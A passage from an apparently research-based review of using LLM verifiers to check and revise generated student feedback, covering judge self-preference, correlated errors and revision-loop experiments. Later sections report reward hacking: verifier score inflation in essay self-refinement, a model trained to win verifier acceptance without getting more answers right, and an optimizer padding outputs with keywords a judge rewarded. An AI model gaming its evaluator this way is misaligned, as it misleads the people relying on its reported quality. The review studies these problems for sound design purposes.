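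Awuni and colleagues instead compared how different judges treated the same family's answers. Qwen answers got 7.6 points more support from the Qwen judge than from the other judges, and Yi answers got the same advantage from the Yi judge. Across the four families, the advantage ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points. It didn't shrink when the analysis controlled for which answers people preferred, although the two annotators agreed only moderately (kappa = 0.48).

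Familiarity may explain much of this preference. Text from a judge's own family was more predictable to that judge, and adjusting for predictability reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. Position was a bigger problem than family, because swapping the order of the two answers changed the judge's result in 55.4% of comparisons.

Telling a judge who wrote a text can bias its scores. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used a task with no correct answer and found no self-preference when the judges weren't told the source. Labelling a choice as the judge's own raised its score and labelling it as another model's lowered it, whether or not the label was true. This supports checking a draft in a fresh context, because the original conversation shows that the model wrote it. The fresh call should also leave out who wrote the draft.

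#### Self-preference with a rubric

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, studied a format closer to a feedback loop, in which the judge decides whether an output meets each criterion. They tested 12 models, first on criteria that a program could check. For each judge, they divided the rate at which it wrongly marked failed criteria as met in its own output by the same rate for unrelated models' output. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

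On coding problems, the ratio was 20.2 for GPT-5, 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about 1 for two of the Gemma models. GPT-5 was also one of the best judges, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so it probably passed very few of the other models' failures, which makes a large ratio easier to reach. When Pombal and colleagues grouped the outputs by how hard they were to judge, GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in the three hardest groups. On a test of following instructions, 11 of the 12 ratios were above 1, but only two were clearly above it.

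The large coding ratio may not be favouritism either. If GPT-5 overlooks an unusual input when writing a program, it may overlook the same input when checking the program. Pombal and colleagues' grouping controls for general difficulty but not for one model's blind spots. Both explanations support using a different verifier for this task, since a model without the same blind spot could catch the error.

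They also tested the models on medical conversations, where many criteria are matters of judgement. There were no known answers, so they compared each judge with a majority vote of five models. GPT-5 gave its own answers about 4 extra points out of 100, and the smallest Gemma model gave its own nearly 11, but the Llama models showed no self-preference. The bias was stronger for criteria about communication than for criteria about accuracy. If feedback follows this pattern, a generator that checks its own comments will overrate their clarity and tone more than their accuracy. OpenAI's o1 overrated its own comments on students' explanations of code, although that study couldn't separate the effect of each criterion.

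Pombal and colleagues also found that self-preference was stronger for criteria that describe a fault, such as "The comment reveals the answer", than for criteria that describe something desirable. It was also much stronger when judges chose between two outputs than when they checked one output against criteria. There is therefore more reason to use a different model as the verifier when a system compares several rejected drafts to pick the best one, if the drafts come from more than one generator.

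### Verifiers from the same family and from other families

Lu and colleagues provide the broadest comparison of verifiers by model family, testing 37 models on nine sets of problems in mathematics, logic and factual knowledge. Each verifier received only the problem and a proposed answer, even when it had written the answer itself. Since every verifier had a fresh context, that can't explain the differences between them.

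They measured verifier gain, the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. In the earlier example, where regenerating could raise the share of good comments from 70% to at most 82%, the gain would be 12 points.

The gain was largest when models checked answers from other families and smallest when they checked their own. Models that were better at solving the problems accepted more of the wrong answers from themselves and their own family, but slightly fewer from other families. Among pairs of different models, verifiers accepted more wrong answers when the two models' solutions tended to be similar. Reasoning training made the Qwen models better at checking other families and worse at checking themselves.

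One explanation is that newer models already check their work as they write. Lu and colleagues searched the answers for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1 to 2% of answers from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. A second check by the same model may then find few errors that the first one missed.

However, the comparison may exaggerate the advantage of checking other families. A strong model checking its own answers encounters only a strong model's errors, while many of the answers it checks from other families come from weaker models, whose errors may be easier to spot. The study may also have understated the benefit of using a different model, because its DeepSeek models were Qwen models that had received further training, so some of the "cross-family" pairs were closely related.

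Checking helped more with mathematics and logic than with factual knowledge. A sudoku solution is much easier to check than to find, but checking a fact usually requires knowing it. In feedback, any competent model can check a quotation against the student's answer, but checking an explanation of ordinal variables requires knowing what they are. A different model that knows the subject better is more likely to help with the explanation than with the quotation.

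### How strong the verifier needs to be

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models solve 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and then check one another's solutions. Models that solved more problems were generally better at checking them. On problems of medium difficulty, the correlation between solving and checking ability was above 0.9. On hard mathematics problems, though, checking accuracy levelled off at about 65% (guessing would give 50%), so a stronger verifier helped little.

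Verifiers also tended to accept a larger share of wrong solutions from stronger generators. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions from Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. The two Qwen models come from the same developer, which may account for some of the drop, but nearly all the verifiers showed the same pattern. Zhou and colleagues found that weak models' solutions often contained obvious errors, such as contradictions, while strong models tended to make one early mistake and then reason consistently from it.

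In a feedback system, upgrading the generator should reduce the number of bad comments, but the verifier may miss a larger share of those that remain. Upgrading the verifier may not fix this. When Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B to verify strong generators' mathematics, neither raised accuracy by more than about 10 percentage points.

A strong verifier helped a weaker generator more than a stronger one. On a set of fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-9B was 10.3 points less accurate than Gemma2-27B. When GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the gap fell to 2.5 points. A school with a limited budget might therefore get better results by pairing a cheap generator with a strong verifier than by spending everything on the generator.

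The verifiers also wrongly rejected good solutions, often because they tried to solve the problem themselves and got it wrong. On hard problems, this mistake appeared in 39% of the false rejections. A reference answer could prevent many of these errors without a stronger model. Models that are better at solving problems also aren't always better at checking feedback. In one experiment on programming hints, a weaker model validated the hints better than a stronger one.

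### Mistakes that different models share

A different model can catch the generator's mistakes only if it doesn't make the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. If they picked randomly among three wrong options, they would match a third of the time. The models matched substantially more often, especially if they had the same developer or architecture. More accurate models also shared more errors, so two leading models from different developers may be less independent than they seem.

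Other studies express this overlap as a number of effective votes. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the panel is worth roughly this many independent judges:

```
n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)
```

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the average correlation between judges' errors was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, or 5.1% of the total. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such items would have been less than one.

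*SynthAVE* (2026) measured how strongly judges' errors correlate on a task of labelling product information for online shops. The average correlation was 0.53 for two judges from the same model family and 0.34 for two from different families. By the formula, a second judge from the same family would add about 0.3 of an independent vote, and one from a different family about 0.5.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reached a similar conclusion with a panel of ten judges that was equivalent to 3.51 independent ones. Changing the model family, prompt style or training seed didn't eliminate the shared errors. Self-preference also persisted in Pombal and colleagues' instruction-following test, although a majority vote of judges from five model families reduced it.

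These correlations describe several judges reading the same text. A feedback loop needs a verifier whose errors differ from the generator's, which is a related but separate matter. A verifier might be unable to write a correct explanation of ordinal variables and still detect that the generator's explanation contradicts the course notes. Giving the verifier those notes may therefore do more to make its errors differ from the generator's than choosing a model from another developer.

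### The study of 594 study-support messages

Most of this evidence comes from tasks with definite answers. In a study separate from the work on DeanLLM, *Towards Reliable Generative AI-Driven Scaffolding*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested verifiers on messages meant to help pupils manage their own learning. Sixty-six pupils aged 12 to 15 at two Australian schools spent 45 minutes reading about AI in medicine and writing a short essay. Software recorded actions such as checking the time or opening the planning tool.

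GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Gemini-Pro then each wrote a message for every pupil at three points in the task, 594 in total. The messages were meant to encourage useful behaviours that the pupil had neglected. The pupils never saw them, so the study can't show whether the messages helped.

#### A model's own report compared with a separate call

Immediately after each message, the generator had to add a paragraph listing the behaviours that the message encouraged. In a separate call, a model received the finished message and descriptions of the behaviours, and made the same kind of list. Two experts labelled 72 of the messages, 24 from each generator, and their agreement had a kappa of about 0.88. The table shows how well the models' lists matched the experts' labels.

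| Model making the list | Agreement, own report | Kappa, own report | Agreement, separate call | Kappa, separate call |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 83.0% | 0.464 | 93.1% | 0.808 |
| Gemini-Pro | 78.6% | 0.428 | 85.4% | 0.603 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 82.1% | 0.482 | 80.3% | 0.526 |

The separate call made a large difference for GPT-4-Turbo and a smaller one for Gemini-Pro. Qian and colleagues conclude that the separate call was significantly better for all three models, but GPT-3.5-Turbo's raw agreement fell slightly and the confidence intervals for its two kappas overlap heavily.

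The improvement for GPT-4-Turbo supports using a fresh call with one clearly defined task. It doesn't show that a different model is better, because each separate verifier read both its own messages and those of the other two models, and the results don't separate the two groups. The comparison is also uneven because the model's own report covered only the messages it had written, while the separate call covered all 72, and the full set may have been easier or harder to label. Song's experiment on code and documents found no significant difference between checking in the same conversation and checking in a fresh session, so the benefit here may come from the more focused instructions as much as from the fresh context.

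The study gives clearer evidence for using a stronger model. All three separate verifiers labelled the same 72 messages with the same kind of prompt, and their kappas rose from 0.526 for GPT-3.5-Turbo to 0.808 for GPT-4-Turbo. The models were in the same order on a public ranking of general ability at the time. However, listing the behaviours that a message encourages is a narrow, factual task, so these results don't show how well the models would judge whether a message is clear or likely to help.

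#### Choosing the better message

In the second test, the models compared pairs of messages for the same pupil at the same point in the task. Experts had checked 432 messages and found obvious violations of the instructions in 48. Qian and colleagues matched these with sound messages to make 80 pairs, and showed the models each pair in both orders. GPT-4-Turbo chose the sound message 70% of the time, while Gemini-Pro (52%) and GPT-3.5-Turbo (48%) did about as well as guessing.

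GPT-4-Turbo's result may reflect a preference for its own messages rather than a stronger verifier's ability to detect errors. It wrote none of the 48 flawed messages and, judging from the counts, wrote the sound message in 48 of the 80 pairs. Across all the messages in the study, it preferred its own about 76% of the time. If it did the same here and guessed on the other 32 pairs, it would choose the sound message 66% of the time, which is within the 95% confidence interval for its actual result (63% to 77%).

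GPT-4-Turbo's 76% preference for its own messages may be partly justified by their quality. The other two judges chose those messages an average of 24.7 percentage points less often, which Qian and colleagues interpret as severe self-preference. But the messages contained no obvious violations and were the most likely to encourage the behaviours that the pupil needed. The other judges were no better than chance at avoiding flawed messages, so their choices are a poor standard for how often GPT-4-Turbo's messages should have been chosen. Measuring its self-preference would require expert judgements of which message in each pair was better overall.

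The order of the messages also affected all three judges' verdicts. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo gave the same verdict in both orders about 71% of the time, and Gemini-Pro did so 77% of the time. When GPT-4-Turbo's verdict depended on the order, the model usually favoured the first message.

The judges also preferred messages that were too long. When only one message in a pair exceeded the 100-word limit in the instructions, all three judges tended to choose that one. On the study's log-odds scale, the effect was about four times as strong for GPT-3.5-Turbo and Gemini-Pro as for GPT-4-Turbo. Using a different model wouldn't have removed this bias, and using one of the two weaker models would have made it worse.

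The study never compared GPT-4-Turbo with an equally strong model from another developer, so it can't show how much a different model would help with feedback. A designer could test this by having experts label a few hundred of the generator's drafts, then giving the drafts to three verifiers with the same prompt and reference material: the generator in a fresh call, a different model of similar ability, and a stronger model. The drafts should include enough bad ones to compare false-acceptance rates. They should also come from the generator the system will use, because a verifier that catches a weaker model's errors may miss those of a stronger one.

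## Experiments on checking and correcting generated feedback

A generator can make mistakes even when it has the correct answers, as GPT-4 did in the Munich mock exam. Herklotz and colleagues found at least one error in 167 of its 2,389 comments (6.99%). Errors were more common where students most needed help, appearing in about 11% of comments on students' wrong answers and 2.6% of comments on their right ones. The 70 students sat the exam in January 2024, so newer models may do better.

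Two of the 38 questions accounted for at least 64 of GPT-4's 167 faulty comments, while 13 questions had none. In one of the two, students had to read quartiles from a new table, but GPT-4 took the values from an older one. In the other, a variable recorded only whether a household had children, but GPT-4 treated it as the number of children. A teacher could find repeated errors like these by reading a few comments per question. A verifier could find them too, but only if its prompt includes the new table and the definition of the variable.

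Fourteen other comments gave one formula for the chi-squared statistic but explained a different one. Both formulas are valid, so a verifier would miss the mismatch if it checked each statement separately and didn't compare the explanation with the formula.

### AutoFeedback

Guo, Latif and colleagues (2024) tested whether a second call to a model could remove two common faults in generated feedback, over-praise and over-inference, in *Using Generative AI and Multi-Agents to Provide Automatic Feedback*. Over-praise is encouragement that the student's work doesn't justify. Over-inference is a conclusion about the student that their answer doesn't support. In one case of over-inference, a student wrote only "this shows how it dissolves" and received feedback crediting them with starting to think about different temperatures.

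The test used 240 middle-school pupils' answers to a question about candy dissolving in cold, room-temperature and hot water. GPT-4o wrote a comment on each answer. A second GPT-4o call received the answer, the scoring rubric, the comment and a description of the two faults, and revised the comment if it found either. Science education researchers then coded the comments from both versions.

| Fault | One call | With the second call | Chi-squared |
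| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Over-praise | 37 (15.42%) | 3 (1.25%) | 31.5 |
| Over-inference | 68 (28.3%) | 17 (7.08%) | 37.2 |
| Both | 23 (9.58%) | 2 (0.83%) | 18.6 |

All three differences are significant at p < 0.001. (Guo and colleagues give the single-call rate of over-inference as 27.20%, but 68 of 240 is 28.3%.) They tested the two columns as separate samples, although both come from the same 240 answers. The drops are too large for this to change the conclusion.

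The paper describes a loop in which the verifier sends a faulty comment back to the generator with suggestions. In the experiment, however, the verifier itself rewrote the comment in a single pass, and the generator and verifier used the same 2024 model. The result therefore supports making a fresh call with a narrow task, but the experiment did not test using a different model or running several rounds.

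The study may not even show that a second call was necessary, because only the second prompt described over-praise and over-inference. The first prompt asked for encouraging feedback that covered the pupil's strengths, which is hard to write honestly when the answer is "erljhfgefb,jkh". GPT-4o told that pupil, "You're on the right path to understanding these concepts." A warning in the first prompt might have prevented many of these faults, but the study didn't test this.

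The raters also coded only the two target faults, so the figures don't capture any other problems that revision introduced. The revised comment on the gibberish answer said that the submission "indicates that you were present to complete the task", which no longer over-praises the pupil but doesn't help them either. In the dissolving example, the revised comment explained that water particles move faster when heated, which is a large part of what the pupil was supposed to work out.

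### Testing a hint by trying to use it

In *Automating Human Tutor-Style Programming Feedback*, Phung, Pădurean and colleagues (2023) built a verifier that tries to use the feedback rather than score it. Ordinary software tests then determine whether the attempt worked.

Their system writes one-sentence hints for students whose Python programs fail. It first runs the student's program to find a failing test. GPT-4 then writes ten corrected programs, and the system picks the one with the fewest changes among those that pass every test. The system gives GPT-4 the failing test and the corrected program, and GPT-4 writes a detailed explanation of the bug and a short hint. The student would see only the hint.

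GPT-3.5 then plays the part of a student. It makes ten attempts to fix the original program without the explanation and ten with it. If n1 attempts succeed without the explanation and n2 succeed with it, the system accepts the hint when:

```
n2 ≥ n1   and   (n2 ≥ 5   or   n2 ≥ n1 + 2.5)
```

The explanation must not make the program harder to fix. Also, either at least half of the attempts with the explanation must succeed, or they must produce at least three more successes than attempts without it. If the hint fails, the system starts again from the beginning. After three failures it sends nothing, and a human tutor can take over.

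In one case, GPT-4 misdiagnosed a program that merged two strings. Over three tries, GPT-3.5 fixed the program in 8, 6 and 5 of ten attempts without GPT-4's explanation and in none with it, so the system rejected all three hints.

Rejecting hints creates a trade-off between precision (the share of sent hints that are good) and coverage (the share of students who get a hint). Two experts counted a hint as good if it was correct, informative and easy to understand, and didn't give away the fix. The table shows precision, with coverage in brackets where it was below 100%.

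| Method | Basic algorithms | Text patterns | Data analysis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4, given only the task and program | 66.0% | 85.4% | 78.3% |
| With a failing test and a corrected program | 82.0% | 91.7% | 93.3% |
| Plus GPT-3.5 check, up to three tries | 94.7% (76.0%) | 97.6% (87.5%) | 95.5% (73.3%) |
| Plus GPT-3.5 check, one try | 91.7% (48.0%) | 96.4% (58.3%) | 94.4% (60.0%) |
| Plus GPT-4 check, up to three tries | 84.8% (92.0%) | 93.5% (95.8%) | 93.1% (96.7%) |
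| Human tutors | 92.0% | 91.7% | 91.7% |

The full system matched the human tutors on precision, but the samples were small. There were only 79 programs, and the 94.7% precision comes from 18 good hints out of 19. The two experts who rated the hints had also written the human tutors' hints, although neither rated their own.

Across the three sets of programs, averaged over the two experts, the system sent 70.5 good hints and 8.5 bad ones without the check, and 59.5 good hints and 2.5 bad ones with it. Students received 6 fewer bad hints and 11 fewer good ones with the check. If the students without a hint get no other help, the check is worthwhile only if a bad hint does at least 1.8 times as much harm as a good one does good. If a tutor helps them instead, the check takes up the tutor's time.

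Allowing only one try cut the number of hints from 62 to 44 without reducing the number of bad ones, so the 18 hints added by later tries were all good. This is better than the theory would suggest, since hard cases should produce more false acceptances on later tries, but 18 hints are too few to rule this out.

GPT-4 did worse as the verifier because it often fixed the program even when the explanation was wrong, so its success was weak evidence that the explanation was right. With GPT-4 checking, the system sent 75 of the 79 hints, and 91% of those were good, only slightly more than the 89% with no check. The method works only if the verifier needs the explanation to fix the program, so this result doesn't mean that weaker models are better judges in general. Current models can probably fix most beginners' programs without an explanation, so anyone using the method today would have to choose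 a weak model on purpose.

The GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 versions follow the same steps with the same cap on tries, so the higher precision with GPT-3.5 can't come simply from more computation. In all three sets, however, giving GPT-4 the failing test and the corrected program raised precision by more than the check did, without reducing coverage.

### Checking the student's work first

Those two inputs help the generator diagnose the student's mistake before it writes a comment, which is a separate task from checking the finished comment. Daheim, Macina and colleagues (2024) studied diagnosis on its own in *Stepwise Verification and Remediation of Student Reasoning Errors*. One model examined a student's solution to a mathematics word problem, and another used the first model's output to write a tutor's reply.

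Models from that time were poor at finding mistakes without help. When judging whether each of 1,002 solutions was right, GPT-3.5 had a macro F1 of 0.59 without a worked solution and 0.97 with one. Llama 3 70B rose from 0.66 to 0.89. Finding the first wrong step was harder, and the best score was 0.70 even with a worked solution. The wrong solutions came from a language model imitating students, so real students' mistakes may be harder or easier to find.

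Four teachers then rated replies in 40 conversations without knowing who or what had written them. When GPT-3.5 replied directly, 15 of the 40 replies were factually correct and 12 identified the cause of the mistake. When it first received a written description of the mistake, 25 were correct and 23 identified the cause. When it received only a general label for the mistake, such as "careless" or "misinterpret", 9 were correct.

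These ratings are not very reliable because the teachers agreed little with each other, with a kappa of 0.25 or less on every question. They rated human teachers' replies correct in only 18 of the 40 conversations, which suggests the correctness criterion didn't suit short tutoring replies very well.

A wrong diagnosis of the mistake can lead to an incorrect reply. With Llama 3 70B, 71% of replies were correct when the diagnosis was right and 33% when it was wrong. Some of this gap may exist because hard problems lead to both bad diagnoses and bad replies. GPT-3.5's replies were correct 62.5% of the time in both cases.

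A system can use both kinds of check, as Phung and colleagues' system does. The diagnosis gives the generator better information, but the generator can still misquote the student or explain the mistake badly, and only a check on the finished comment would catch those errors.

### Checking quotations with ordinary code

Some checks on the finished comment don't need a model. Becattini, Caselli and colleagues (2026), in *CAPRA*, describe a system for feedback on software design reports in which models must support their criticisms with quotations from the student's report. Code then searches the report for the passage most similar to each quotation:

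```
similarity = 1 − (character edits needed to make them match) / (length of the longer text)
```

The system discards a criticism if the similarity is below 0.45. Otherwise, it adjusts the model's confidence score for the criticism, then deletes the criticism if the score is under 0.65. If a criticism has no quotation, the system halves its confidence score instead of discarding it immediately, to avoid losing valid points. But if scores start at 1 or below, a halved score can't exceed 0.5, so the 0.65 cutoff removes all of these criticisms anyway. The system received generally good ratings in a test on ten reports, but the test didn't include a version without the quotation check, so it doesn't show how much the check contributed.

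*A Risk-Adaptive and Evidence-Constrained Framework for Generative AI Feedback in Programming Education* (2026) reports a stricter check that keeps a reference to the student's code only if it matches the code exactly. Across 544 comments, the check removed 484 references, and only 16 comments contained an exact match. Some of the removed references may have been slightly altered copies of real code, so the number removed doesn't measure how often the model invented code.

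Quotation checks miss false statements about genuine quotations. In the data on Python feedback from Jain and colleagues, human experts marked 453 comments as invalid. Of these, 91 referred to code that didn't exist and 362 made an incorrect suggestion, so a perfect check for nonexistent code would have caught only about a fifth of them. Such a check would always give a result, whereas 9.7% of the LLM verifiers' verdicts were unusable because fields in the output were missing or didn't match. A revision loop has to rerun the verifier in such cases, because treating a missing verdict as a rejection would send many good drafts for revision.

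### Newer comparisons with and without a verifier

Cao and colleagues compared comments before and after one round of checking and revision, using 208 answers from a graduate course and six ways of prompting GPT-4o. The share of comments that judged the student's answer correctly rose from 82–93%, depending on the prompt, to 95–98%. The share that contained all four desired components (a criticism, a strength, a next step and encouragement to take charge of one's own learning) rose from an average of 28% to 98%.

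The rise in components is weak evidence for the verifier, because the critique told the generator which components to add. Better initial instructions also made a large difference. With course material and step-by-step reasoning, only 1% of first drafts had all four components, but adding a description of learner-centred feedback to the prompt raised this to 63%. *Beyond Correctness* (Ippisch, Herklotz and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up to the Munich study, likewise found that a carefully written prompt gave the best balance of quality and cost among the methods tested, none of which used a verifier.

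The rise in accuracy is more convincing, since a general instruction doesn't identify which answers the generator has misjudged. However, the rating method changed between rounds. Research assistants coded the first drafts themselves, but for the revised drafts they checked GPT-4o's ratings. If they overlooked some of GPT-4o's mistakes, the improvement would look larger than it was. The experiment also had no condition in which the generator revised its comments without a critique, so the extra attempt alone may explain part of the gain.

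*REFINE* (Fawzi, Neshaei and colleagues, 2026) uses a more careful revision step. A verifier passes or fails each part of a comment on a mathematical proof, and the generator rewrites only the parts that fail. This should limit damage to the parts that were already good. On 25 comments, the verifier agreed with two experts at an average kappa of 0.95. Agreement was lowest, at 0.77, on whether the suggested next step was correct, which is also one of the most harmful things to get wrong.

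Fawzi and colleagues report that the loop significantly improved feedback on 177 student solutions. But the same kind of verifier guided the revisions and measured the improvement, so some of the gain may come from the generator fitting its output to the verifier. The agreement with experts makes this less worrying but doesn't rule it out, because revision can produce errors that weren't in the sample the experts saw.

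Human ratings avoid this circularity. *TeachMateGPT* (2026) describes a system for a related task, writing science test questions. When the researchers removed only the verification step, three teachers' average rating for how well the questions suited their teaching purpose fell from 4.90 to 3.25. This is a large effect for one component, although removing the step also removed the computation it used.

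*FeedEval* (2026) comes closer to isolating the verifier's judgement, because it compares essay feedback that a verifier model scored high with feedback that it scored low. Using a 1-to-5 scale, three education experts rated feedback on 300 essays. The high-scored feedback averaged 4.67 for usefulness and 3.62 for faithfulness to the essay, while the low-scored feedback averaged 1.30 and 1.53. The verifier's scores clearly reflected something that experts value. But this comparison exaggerates the benefit of filtering in practice, where the alternative is unfiltered feedback rather than only low-scored feedback.

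### What happens after someone reads the feedback

The *FeedEval* experts also compared essays revised with each kind of feedback, and preferred the ones based on high-scored feedback 70.3% of the time. A small language model revised the essays, so this result shows that the better feedback was easier to act on, but not that a student would have learned more from it.

Evidence from real students suggests that checking feedback could matter. In *A Classroom Study of LLM-Generated Feedback Intervention in Introductory Programming*, Heickal (2026) randomly gave students with failing programs a written hint, an AI-generated test case that their program should fail, or no AI feedback. Hints were associated with higher completion rates and faster progress to a correct program. The effect of the test cases depended heavily on whether they were valid. A system could check validity automatically by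 running a known correct program on each test case, but the experiment did not compare checked feedback with unchecked feedback.

A trial at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025 gave real peer reviewers automatically checked feedback and compared them with reviewers who received no feedback. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026) makes a stronger comparison. In a course with 354 students, those who received feedback from human assistants who had seen AI suggestions revised their work better than those whose assistants worked alone. Because the assistants decided which suggestions to pass on, the result supports checking by people but doesn't show whether a second model could check feedback as well.

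## Experiments on repeated revision

Most of the experiments above revised each comment only once. More rounds can fix a bad draft, but they can also damage a good one or shift it towards whatever the verifier scores highly. To find out whether extra rounds help overall, researchers have to measure quality after each one without relying on the verifier that guides the revisions. They have mostly done this with essays, mathematics and code, so the results are only indirect evidence about feedback comments.

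### Score inflation in essay revision

Score inflation means that the verifier's scores rise over the rounds while quality, as judged by people, does not. Pan, He and colleagues (2024) measured this most clearly in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*. They put 23 personal essays from college applications through five rounds of scoring and rewriting. In each round, the verifier scored the essay from 1 to 10 overall and for conventions (grammar and punctuation), depth, details and style, and the generator rewrote it using the scores and the verifier's comments. GPT-3.5 was both verifier and generator in one set of runs, and GPT-4 was both in another.

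Pan and colleagues hired 23 people with a background in the humanities to score the essays with the same rubric. Three people read each version, and nobody read two versions from the same run, so they couldn't give a version credit just for improving on an earlier one. The verifier, by contrast, received earlier versions. For comparison, a fresh call to the same model also scored each essay on its own, and the generator never received those scores.

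With GPT-3.5, the verifier and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores. Over successive rounds, the verifier's scores rose well above the human scores and levelled off, while the human scores fell in the last round. Scores from fresh calls stayed close to the human scores. GPT-3.5 could therefore score these essays reasonably well one at a time, and the inflation came from scoring them inside the loop.

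Conventions was the only criterion on which both the verifier's scores and the human scores kept rising. On the other three, the human scores stopped improving after the first round and sometimes fell in the last few. This is probably because a grammar mistake is a specific fault with a definite fix, whereas an essay can always have more "depth". If the same is true of feedback, repeated revision should be safer for adding a missing next step than for raising a general clarity score.

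In one published run, small edits raised the scores of a student's essay about leading a school choral speaking team. The essay ended with a joke about finishing in the top three. After the verifier's feedback called for deeper reflection, the generator changed a few words ("heavy rain" became "torrential rain") and added two sentences about trust, motivation and collaboration after the joke. The depth score rose from 7 to 9 and the details score from 8 to 9. In the next round, the generator returned the same text and the verifier lowered depth to 8 and details to 7, so noise alone can change a score by two points.

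Pan and colleagues found that the results depended heavily on how many earlier rounds the generator and the verifier each saw, which was either one or three. When both saw the same number, the verifier's scores diverged from the human scores, and the gap was wider with three rounds than with one. When one role saw three rounds and the other saw one, the gap was not statistically significant. Pan and colleagues suspect that a shared history leads both roles to misread the rubric in the same way. Each setting had only 23 essays, though, so a smaller gap could have gone undetected.

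This is a reason to score every draft in a fresh call that contains no earlier drafts or scores. But fresh calls may not be enough. In this experiment they had no influence on the rewriting, and their scores might have drifted too if the generator had revised the essays to raise them.

GPT-4's scores were less inflated. They exceeded the human scores in the middle rounds, but the human scores later rose and narrowed the gap. With only two models to compare, it is hard to say whether GPT-4's greater ability explains this. Pan and colleagues also attribute inflation to using one model in both roles, since the generator and the verifier would then be prone to the same shortcuts. They did not test this with a different model as the verifier.

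### Later tests with other verifiers

*Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (Alexander, 2026) tested different models as generator and verifier. The generator had to find a dataset, analyse it and write a short paper. The verifier scored the project on 26 items, and the generator revised it twice. Seven models from five developers took both roles in all 49 combinations, with three runs of each. The average score rose from 59% to 76%.

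Models scored their own final projects about 9 points higher than the other models scored the same projects. Using a different model as the verifier would avoid this gap, but self-preference may not explain all of it. By the final round, the generator had revised the project twice to satisfy the same model acting as verifier, so some of the gap may come from fitting the project to that verifier's comments.

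Alexander also ran a control that most studies lack, in which the generators revised their projects twice with the same time and tools but no scores, comments or error reports. Excluding Claude Haiku 4.5, they averaged 74% without feedback and 78% with it, as scored by models other than the one in the loop. Giving the generator the whole budget in a single session brought four of the seven models within three points of their final score with feedback. Much of the verifier's apparent benefit therefore came from the generators doing more work.

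A program also tested whether each project ran from start to finish and produced a paper, a check that doesn't depend on any model's opinion. At first, 73% of projects passed. After two revisions, 79% passed with feedback and 80% without it. Human markers scored student projects in a separate comparison but didn't score the models' projects, so the study can't show whether people would have agreed that the rest of the work improved.

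The choice of models mattered more than whether the generator and verifier were different models. Scores rose by only 3 points with Claude Opus 5.5 as the generator and by 46 with Haiku 4.5, partly because Haiku had more room to improve. Weaker verifiers generally did not improve stronger generators' work.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (Kim, 2026) reports an experiment on a task where a program can measure quality exactly. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite converted pictures of tables into web code, then went through seven rounds of scoring its output, listing the errors and revising. A program scored each version from 0 to 1 by comparing it with the correct code, but the models were never given these scores.

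On 476 financial tables, repeated revision lowered average quality from 0.792 to 0.772, making 41.6% of the tables worse and 23.9% better. On 272 tables from a wider range of documents, it made a quarter of the tables worse, but the average barely changed because gains elsewhere offset the losses.

Kim repeated the loop on 99 of the financial tables with only a general instruction to improve the output, and quality fell by the same amount, so the verifier's critiques weren't the main cause of the harm. Telling the model to improve output that was already mostly right was enough to make it introduce errors. Telling it to preserve the table's structure reduced the number of severe losses, but this became unreliable when the model also received critiques. For feedback, this supports using critiques that identify which parts of the comment to keep, though the generator may not follow them.

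Some of the revised tables were better than the originals, so a good verifier could have picked them out. Kim had two GPT models and Claude Opus score the saved versions of the financial tables, and none picked significantly better than chance. These tests covered only 75 to 143 tables. For Claude Opus, the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.008 worse than random choice to 0.022 better, so a useful advantage is still possible. The GPT and Claude models also only chose among versions produced from Gemini's critiques, and didn't write critiques themselves.

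A verifier from another model family may accept inflated work as readily as the original verifier. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) trained a small model by rewarding it whenever a verifier accepted its answers to school-level word problems. The acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94%, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 20%. The share of wrong answers that other verifiers accepted also rose, from 48% to 57% for a Llama model and from 76% to 92% for a Gemma model. Training puts far more pressure on a verifier than three rounds of revision do, but the result suggests that models from different families share some weaknesses.

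*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automatic system that rewrote a model's instructions to raise a verifier's scores. The verifier gave high scores for certain keywords, so the system told the model to begin every explanation with a stock passage full of them. A feedback loop could go wrong in the same way if its verifier rewarded phrases such as "next step" without checking whether the step made sense. In the same project, the developers adjusted a verifier on 15 folders of code until it matched human labels 80% of the time, but it matched only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54 code projects.

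### Right answers that the verifier keeps rejecting

Inflation makes a loop stop too early or report a false success. A loop can also continue after it should have stopped. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, using eight models with 3 to 120 billion parameters on mathematics, science and common-sense questions.

The model wrote its answer as a list of steps and then checked it. If it judged the answer wrong, it looked for the first mistaken step, kept everything before it and rewrote the rest. It repeated this until it accepted an answer, failed to find the mistake or reached the limit on rounds.

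Over the rounds, the models flagged a growing share of the wrong answers, but the share of right answers they left alone fell sharply. Overall checking accuracy stayed between 60% and 80% for most models, which hid this drop. Samanta and colleagues also asked for nine checks per round and tried different rules for combining them.

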